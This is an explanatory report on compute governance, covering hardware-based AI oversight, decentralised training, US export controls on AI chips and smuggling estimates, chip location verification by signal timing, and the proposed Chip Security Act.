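# Compute governance and permissionless infrastructure as levers for AI oversight

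## What are compute governance and permissionless infrastructure?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI), or to enforce rules on it, by controlling the hardware it needs. "Compute" means processing power. Permissionless infrastructure is a network of computers that anyone can join, supply or use without an operator's approval. Compute governance relies on the companies that make, own and rent out computers, but a permissionless network lets its users do without some of those companies.

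A rule on AI needs a point at which somebody can check whether developers and users follow it, and act if they do not. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argue that every major framework, from the European Union's AI Act to AI companies' own safety policies, assumes an identifiable developer, deployer or operator whom an authority can sanction or correct. That assumption is fair for a large company with a registered office but weaker for the technology itself, because a finished AI model is a computer file that people can copy.

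### Chips, training and models

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Training uses data to set those numbers. The model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, and the computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

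Both activities consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions on decimal numbers. Each such operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computation a training run used. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for these calculations. For a large training run, engineers use fast connections to link thousands of AI chips into a cluster, which works as one machine. Most developers rent a cluster from a cloud service, a company that lets customers use its computers over the internet.

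Some developers keep their models' parameters secret and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Developers cannot take these models back once they have released them.

### The case for hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) is the source of the standard argument for using hardware as the checkpoint. AI development takes three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, and whoever publishes them loses control over who uses them, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that sits in one place, and while it is running one person's calculation it can't run anyone else's.

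Finished models are as hard to contain as algorithms. Researchers needed only one chip and $200 to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Thieves could also steal a private model, and running a single copy takes little hardware. Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot rely on catching harmful uses after release. Regulators also need some control over development, which requires the most hardware.

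According to the paper, four properties of compute make such a hold feasible. Compute is detectable, because large clusters fill industrial buildings and draw tens of megawatts of power. It is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can prevent others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each one performs. Its supply chain is also concentrated. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips and depended on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built.

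Some of these properties are less reliable than others. Market concentration could change, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are calculating, and many data centres mix AI with other work. Regulators have also not made measurement as easy in practice as it is in principle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines the EU's rules, a US executive order revoked in January 2025, and Britain's voluntary scheme. None of them included an independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report.

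Governments can use their control over compute in three ways, which Sastry and colleagues call visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing and running which AI systems. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they are developing a model with "systemic risk", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act defines this class partly by a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used in training.

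Allocation means influencing who gets computing power. The US National AI Research Resource does this by giving academics access to computers they could not otherwise afford. Export controls also allocate computing power, by withholding chips from chosen countries.

Enforcement means stopping or punishing a breach of the rules. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip with a digital licence that a regulator must renew periodically. If the licence lapses, the chip slows down or stops. In 2024 they called such mechanisms "highly speculative" and offered them as directions for research, whereas reporting duties and export controls already existed.

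Even complete control of large computing clusters would miss some dangers. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what a general model like GPT-4 needed, and a harmful biological model might need just as few. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for any given ability each year. Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models will still need the most compute for as long as adding compute keeps improving performance. This is a reasonable argument about frontier models, but it doesn't address dangerous abilities that once required a frontier model and can later be reproduced on cheaper hardware.

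They also worry about abuse. Records of who computes what can expose private and commercial secrets, and a government could misuse the power to switch off computers. They therefore want controls to cover only industrial-scale AI hardware, not consumer devices. This is a narrow target, since they estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

### What a training run needs

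Simple arithmetic gives the amount of hardware behind a model. For large language models in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the European Commission (2025) uses this approximation in its guidelines on the AI Act:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, because the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

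Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At about 40% of the peak, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so one chip would need roughly 475 years. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip completes about 3.46 × 10^21 operations, so finishing in that time would take about 1,740 chips.

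A developer can also work in the other direction and calculate the FLOP by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The European Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%.

Running 1,740 H100 chips leaves a physical trace. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues, so 1,740 chips draw about 2.2 megawatts before cooling and networking, close to the demand of 2,000 American homes. Someone has to sell the chips, house them and supply the electricity. If the developer rents them, the cloud service bills for more than four million chip-hours. Ansari counts such billing records among the monitoring tools governments could use today.

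However, two megawatts is not much for a data centre, so a run of this size could easily go unnoticed from outside. Training larger models takes more chips and power, which makes it easier to detect. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the scientific assessment summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. On the same assumptions as before, a run of that size would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw about 37 megawatts.

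Outsiders can find sites on that scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that the research group built from satellite images, permits and other open sources. At launch, the database covered 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide.

### Networks that admit anyone

A developer who wants to rent 1,740 chips from a cloud service has to open an account. The company can ask who the customer is, refuse the order or close the account later, and a court or regulator can tell it to do so. A permissionless network has no such gatekeeper. Participants run its software on their own machines, and anyone who follows the technical rules and pays any fees can join. Hu and Rong describe a range of places to run AI, from commercial clouds through privately owned machines to decentralised compute markets such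 as Akash and io.net, where anyone can rent chips or offer them for rent.

Most computing is permissionless in the broad sense that nobody has to ask before writing or running a program. Sastry and colleagues accept that this freedom is a large part of why digital technology has brought so much economic growth.

Permissionless networks of the narrower kind usually keep their accounts on a blockchain, a ledger of which many computers hold identical copies. Entries are added in batches, and each batch contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before. Altering an old entry makes every later fingerprint wrong, so the other computers reject the altered copy. A token here is a unit of value or of rights that the ledger assigns to the holder of a secret key, unrelated to the tokens of text in a training run. A network can pay tokens to people who contribute machines and collect them from people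 who use the machines, without a bank or a signed contract.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written whenever somebody calls it. It can hold tokens and release them once a condition is met. Unless its developers built in a way to change it, they have no more power over it than anyone else.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to see or change. It lets a customer run private work on someone else's computer, as long as the protection withstands attack. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about what it is or what software it runs. The processor signs the statement with a key its manufacturer installed, and a remote party can check the signature before trusting the machine.

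Enclaves can hinder oversight or help it. Hu and Rong point out that, on an open compute market, enclaves keep even a machine's administrator from seeing what it is computing. But Sastry and colleagues hope that similar techniques could let a developer prove to an inspector what a cluster has been doing without revealing trade secrets. The effect on oversight depends largely on who holds the keys and who can see the proof.

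According to Hu and Rong, oversight of a permissionless system can fail in two ways. Sometimes the authorities cannot find anyone responsible. In other cases they know who wrote or launched the software, but that person cannot change or stop it. More identity checks might help with the first problem but would not help with the second.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Training, too, can extend beyond a single data centre, and policy debates often conflate two ways of doing this. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose separate names for them. Distributed training takes place at several distant sites under one coordinating organisation. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre. Decentralised training uses computers that a community contributes, without a central coordinator. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1,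 a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect, trained on chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections.

The engineering is much the same. Each site holds a copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the data, and merges its changes with those of the other sites. Older methods merge after every training step, which requires very fast links. With low-communication training, sites exchange much less data each time or exchange it much less often, in some cases once every 500 steps.

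Large companies spread training across several sites because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place; by 2025 the biggest runs needed well over 100 megawatts. People build decentralised systems because they want models that no large company owns.

The distinction matters to regulators because a distributed run has one company behind it, with more buildings for the authorities to find, while a decentralised run may have contributors in many countries, none of whom can halt it alone. No run met the strict definition in 2025. Kryś and colleagues note that no training protocol had become fully decentralised, and INTELLECT-1 had a company organising it. A more practical definition counts training as decentralised whenever many independent parties contribute the computers for one model. Such a run need not be permissionless. An organiser can vet every contributor or let the software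 admit anyone, as Prime Intellect did for its later model INTELLECT-2.

Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute but do not reduce how much they need. Under either arrangement, the model in the example above would still take 6 × 10^24 operations, and so at least 1,740 H100s for 100 days at the same efficiency. That is about 220 eight-chip servers, each drawing roughly as much power as a home charger for an electric car. If 220 people in different cities owned one each, no satellite image would show the cluster, but each owner would still have had to obtain the chips.

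## Can export controls decide who gets AI chips?

Export controls have made AI chips scarcer and more expensive in China but have not kept the chips out. An export control bars companies from sending certain goods to certain countries without the government's permission. The United States has applied such controls to AI chips since October 2022, mainly against China. The success of these controls depends a good deal on how many companies handle a chip before it reaches its user.

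### From the design to the data centre

The AI chip supply chain is most concentrated at its start, where Nvidia, TSMC and ASML dominate. ASML's lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Other toolmakers, such as Japan's Tokyo Electron, supply equipment that coats and etches the wafers. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and mounted next to the processor so that data reach it quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. A government that wants to slow another country's chip industry therefore has to deal with only a handful of firms.

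Many more companies handle the chip once it is finished. A manufacturer such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus builds it into a server, often with seven other chips. The server may then pass through a distributor and a reseller before a cloud company or another user installs it. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that each sale gives somebody an opportunity to divert the chip. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American investigators have trouble detecting a diversion or intervening. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, found middlemen in every known case of diversion.

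### How a licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It publishes a list of goods defined by their technical characteristics. Before exporting a product, a company must check whether it is on the list, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will use it for. If these facts mean the export needs a licence, the company must apply for one. BIS may refuse nearly all applications for a destination or judge them case by case, and it can attach conditions to an approval.

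The licence requirement still applies after the first sale, so a Malaysian firm that resells a controlled chip to China also needs a licence. The rules also cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, so the US government can regulate a chip that never enters the United States.

BIS measures AI chips mainly by total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, BIS has controlled chips that score 4,800 or more, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

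BIS can't watch every sale. According to Feldgoise, it relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. Stopping all smuggling would be impossible, so the realistic aim is to find and break up large rings.

### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and so remained legal to sell in China. A year later BIS dropped the connection test, which restricted both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a total processing performance of only about 2,400. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

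The most ambitious export control on AI chips was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It divided the world into three tiers: close allies could buy almost freely, China and other adversaries remained shut out, and every country in between, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, faced a cap. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at a total processing performance of 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027. Each H100 counts for 15,800, so the cap is about 50,000 H100s. Chips below the control threshold, including the H20, did not count toward it.

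The caps never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule would stifle innovation and harm relations with the countries in the middle tier.

Policy towards China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, after Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion worth. It relented in July, but China's government then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell it case by case.

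The H200 scores about the same as the H100 and nearly seven times as high as the H20. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that remained off limits. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, according to IFP, an American think tank. But permission to sell the H200 did not lead to lasting trade. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. In the previous quarter, it had still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips.

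### How many chips get through

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee reports no public evidence of it before then. Industry sources told Allen that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024. That year, journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. When some smugglers learned that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines.

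Epoch AI added up the public allegations for 2024 and 2025 from indictments and investigative journalism. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips. Because some chips are much faster than others, Epoch AI also converted the total into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity, and got about 282,000.

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which passed servers on to China through brokers. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

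Feldgoise treats the more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed as a minimum. Epoch AI does not treat its own tally as a minimum, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI's caution seems right. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. At the scheme's average price, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents. A plea deal supports the claim that chips in the Hao Global case reached China, but that case involved just 1,776 H100s. The main evidence against Megaspeed is a gap in an inventory. The documented minimum is therefore much smaller than the headline total, even though the real amount is probably larger.

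Epoch AI uses two models to estimate the hidden part. The first starts with the allegations, discounts them for errors and exaggeration, and divides the result by the share of smuggling that is discovered. Nobody knows that share, so Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expects a higher discovery rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments.

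Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. Suppose 200,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. The true total would be 250,000 if 80% of smuggling is detected, and 2 million if only 10% is. Epoch AI's median estimate from this model is about 530,000.

The second model estimates sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers need to advertise. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate for the two years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

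Epoch AI borrowed much of that method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). CNAS had also examined online listings, which implied that sellers had about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024, though it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
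|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.09 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for the two years, close to Epoch AI's count, and equates it with one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The agreement between these estimates provides only limited reassurance because they share methods and some of the same news reports. Epoch AI also averages its two models, which it acknowledges narrows the range. The uncertainty is probably wider than the table shows.

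Customs records provide a more independent check on the allegations about Malaysian data centres. According to an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with the allegations.

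Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026) and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed. The Justice Department is investigating that company too (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

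### The chip bills in the 2027 defence bill

By the time of the hearing, Congress was close to writing new controls into law. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers had moved in July 2026 to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing had denounced them. A separate chip bill could easily stall, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Attached measures can still be removed, though. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a similar one, the GAIN AI Act.

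This time all three stayed in. A senior House Republican released the text of the bill for fiscal 2027 on December 8, 2026, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that it contained all of the following measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act gives Congress power over exports of advanced chips. It would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and, in Faisal's account, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
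- The Chip Security Act would make companies keep track of the chips they export.
- The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The text would also direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. None of this was law yet, but the House could vote on the bill as early as that week.

Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from servicing them. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies can currently export to China. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own rules. They have reason to hesitate, since ASML expects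 about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

### Can China make its own chips?

The equipment rules matter because a country that cannot buy chips can try to make them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two obstacles for China. Without the best chipmaking machines, it is costly for China to produce chips at the enormous scale leading AI developers need. The software for Chinese chips is also less reliable and less well documented than Nvidia's. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, although they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost.

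*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

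That is a fourteenfold gap. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that rate, a fourteenfold increase takes almost three years. This is only a rough guide to China's delay, because a developer can spread its work over several sites and the comparison covers only one building in each country.

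Chatham House, a London think tank, has argued that chips are not a lasting chokepoint, and much evidence supports that view. Central estimates put the number of smuggled chips in the hundreds of thousands, and each time the controls tighten, Chinese buyers have another reason to support domestic suppliers. Developers can also get more out of fewer or less powerful chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek upset assumptions about global competition with its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the controls.

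However, even a temporary chokepoint can be useful, and prices suggest that this one still has some force. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One dealer, identified only as Mike, sold $180 million of chips for more than $230 million. Buyers would be unlikely to pay such premiums, and go without a warranty or official support, if Huawei could supply equally good chips in the quantities they wanted.

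Smuggling also looks smaller when compared with total production. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about three times Epoch's central estimate of all the AI compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Smuggling can supply a developer, but it would have to grow very fast for a whole country to keep up with the United States.

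The shortage affects training models more than running them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which together have the computing speed of only 224,000 H100s. But an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running finished models, so measuring China's hardware in H100-equivalents understates the country's ability to serve AI to many users.

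On this evidence, export controls can delay China's largest-scale AI development by some years, but they cannot permanently determine who gets chips. The delay is most useful if governments use it to build other forms of oversight, which the controls don't require them to do.

### Who holds the chips and what they do with them

A licence decision determines where a chip may go and who may own it. The owner can then train any model it likes, unless the licence says otherwise. American developers, who hold much of the world's AI hardware, need no export licence to use it at home, so the controls don't limit their work there.

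Officials can also use export licences to set conditions on how buyers behave. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let data-centre operators avoid some of its limits if they gained "verified end user" status by meeting security and reporting conditions. Such conditions work only while customers want American chips enough to accept them, and a foreign government can undercut them by telling its companies to buy elsewhere, as China did when it restricted the H20. If China becomes self-sufficient in AI chips, its companies will not need American licences or have to accept their conditions.

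Smuggling also makes oversight harder, because a company that buys a smuggled server has a strong reason to hide it, whereas an open sale leaves invoices and an address. Export controls can therefore lead companies to hide some of the hardware that regulators most want to see.

Chinese customers can also use chips without owning or smuggling them. Current US rules generally allow them to rent chips in other countries, subject to checks on who they are and what they are doing. Epoch AI leaves these rentals out of its smuggling estimates. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, complained that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

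Even modest leaks matter to a regulator who wants to prevent one dangerous training run. The Hao Global case alone involved slightly more H100s than the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would need. The Supermicro servers that prosecutors say reached China in two months of 2025 had roughly enough capacity for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations. But brokers probably scattered them among many buyers, so a single developer would have had to gather and connect them before attempting such a run.

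## Can chips report where they are, or refuse to run?

AI chips can already report roughly where they are, but no AI chip on the market can reliably refuse to run when its owner breaks a rule. Location reports would help with a basic weakness of export controls. BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export, as Tao Burga of the think tank IFP explained in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* A chip that needed permission to run would give officials more power, because they could stop a computation without going to the building where the chip is.

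### How a ping limits the possible distance

A chip could find its location using GPS or nearby mobile masts and wifi routers, but its owner could fool either method by controlling the surroundings that the chip measures. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the accuracy of GPS at 3 to 100 metres. However, satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Detecting masts and routers would place a chip within 50 to 500 metres in most cities, but this usually requires an extra antenna and relies on infrastructure that is easy to manipulate.

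Ping-based location verification uses the travel time of a signal, which an owner can lengthen but can't shorten below a physical limit. One check has four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip.
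4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The random number has to be new each time. Otherwise the owner could record an answer and replay it later from a computer near the server.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid answer from a chip after 3 milliseconds. The signal spent at most 1.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 300 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a round trip through fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there.

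In practice the chip will be nearer than the limit, because cables bend, routers delay traffic, and the chip takes time to sign its answer. The owner can also delay the answer on purpose. All of these can only make the chip look farther away. Radio signals in air travel about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre, so a cautious estimate would allow 300 km per millisecond, the most any signal can cover. That widens the circle around Singapore to 450 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

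A slow answer reveals much less about a chip's location than a fast one. If the round trip takes 40 milliseconds, the limit is 4,000 km and the circle contains both cities, so the chip may be in China or in Singapore with a poor connection. Operators therefore need servers close to the data centres they want to check, especially near borders. If a chip is 100 km from a restricted country, they can rule out that country only with a nearby server and a round trip of less than a millisecond. Using several servers narrows the possible area, because the chip must be inside all of their circles.

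CSET estimates that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about 0.3 milliseconds to travel that distance and back. This accuracy is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which of two neighbouring data centres.

To locate chips more precisely, some systems assume typical internet speeds instead of the physical maximum. IAPS warns that an owner could exploit this with "dark fibre", a private line that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. The signal would arrive sooner than assumed, so the chip would seem nearer than it was. Using the physical maximum prevents this trick but gives a larger circle of possible locations.

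The method also assumes that the key never leaves the chip. If an owner can copy the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore can answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, argue that somebody with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. That is encouraging, but a working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, some owned by people trying to fool it.

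### Which methods pass CSET's tests

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, compares pings with the alternatives. In an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise listed the five kinds of method it reviews: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, methods based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

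The researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. The researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

Smugglers have put copied serial numbers on substitute machines, a trick that a video call or a list of serial numbers would not expose. A ping would expose it, because a false label does not give a machine the missing chip's key. This works only if the keys are secure.

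Inspectors can also catch diversion if they examine the hardware closely and owners can't predict which servers they will ask to see. If a company has diverted 10% of its servers, an inspector who picks 20 at random from the sales records has an 88% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what physical inspections and pings would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

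Running millions of scenarios shows that the ranking holds across the researchers' assumptions, but it adds no new observations of how smugglers behave and cannot reveal an attack that the model left out. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He still sees inspections as a useful supplement to these checks, particularly for following up a suspicious ping.

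The claim that pings are cheap is plausible. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In a Russian smuggling case that AI Frontiers describes, more than 8,000 chips were worth $300 million. At that price, $1 million would buy about 27 chips. Investigating leads from the pings would cost extra.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

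The Chip Security Act, one of the bills included in the December 2026 text of the annual defence bill, would legally require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version covered high-performance AI chips in two existing export-control categories. It would have required companies to equip the chips with "chip security mechanisms" before export, and to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

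The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a security mechanism could be software, firmware (the built-in software that controls a device), hardware, or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these options, and one would be enough.

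Commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, which would cover chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion as far as practicable, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, so Commerce could not wait for a better design. If the defence bill became law in December 2026 with the same deadline, the requirement could start as late as December 2027.

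Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the original bill had shorter deadlines and that owners could prepare for "periodic" audits, which need not be surprise audits. One year does look generous for methods that already exist. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that policymakers could introduce in about a year.

The choice of mechanism matters more than the deadline. The bill would allow inspections, ping-based signals or company attestations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The Act would add little to existing paperwork if Commerce accepted attestations alone, but requiring pings backed by inspections would make it much harder to hide the diversion of chips in bulk.

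The Act would not require chips to refuse to run. *The Chip Security Act*, a page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means disabling a chip outside an approved area.

### Is tracking untested?

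The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia was more positive in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing. MIT Technology Review, which published Foster's account on November 12, 2026, asked Nvidia to confirm it, but Nvidia did not respond.

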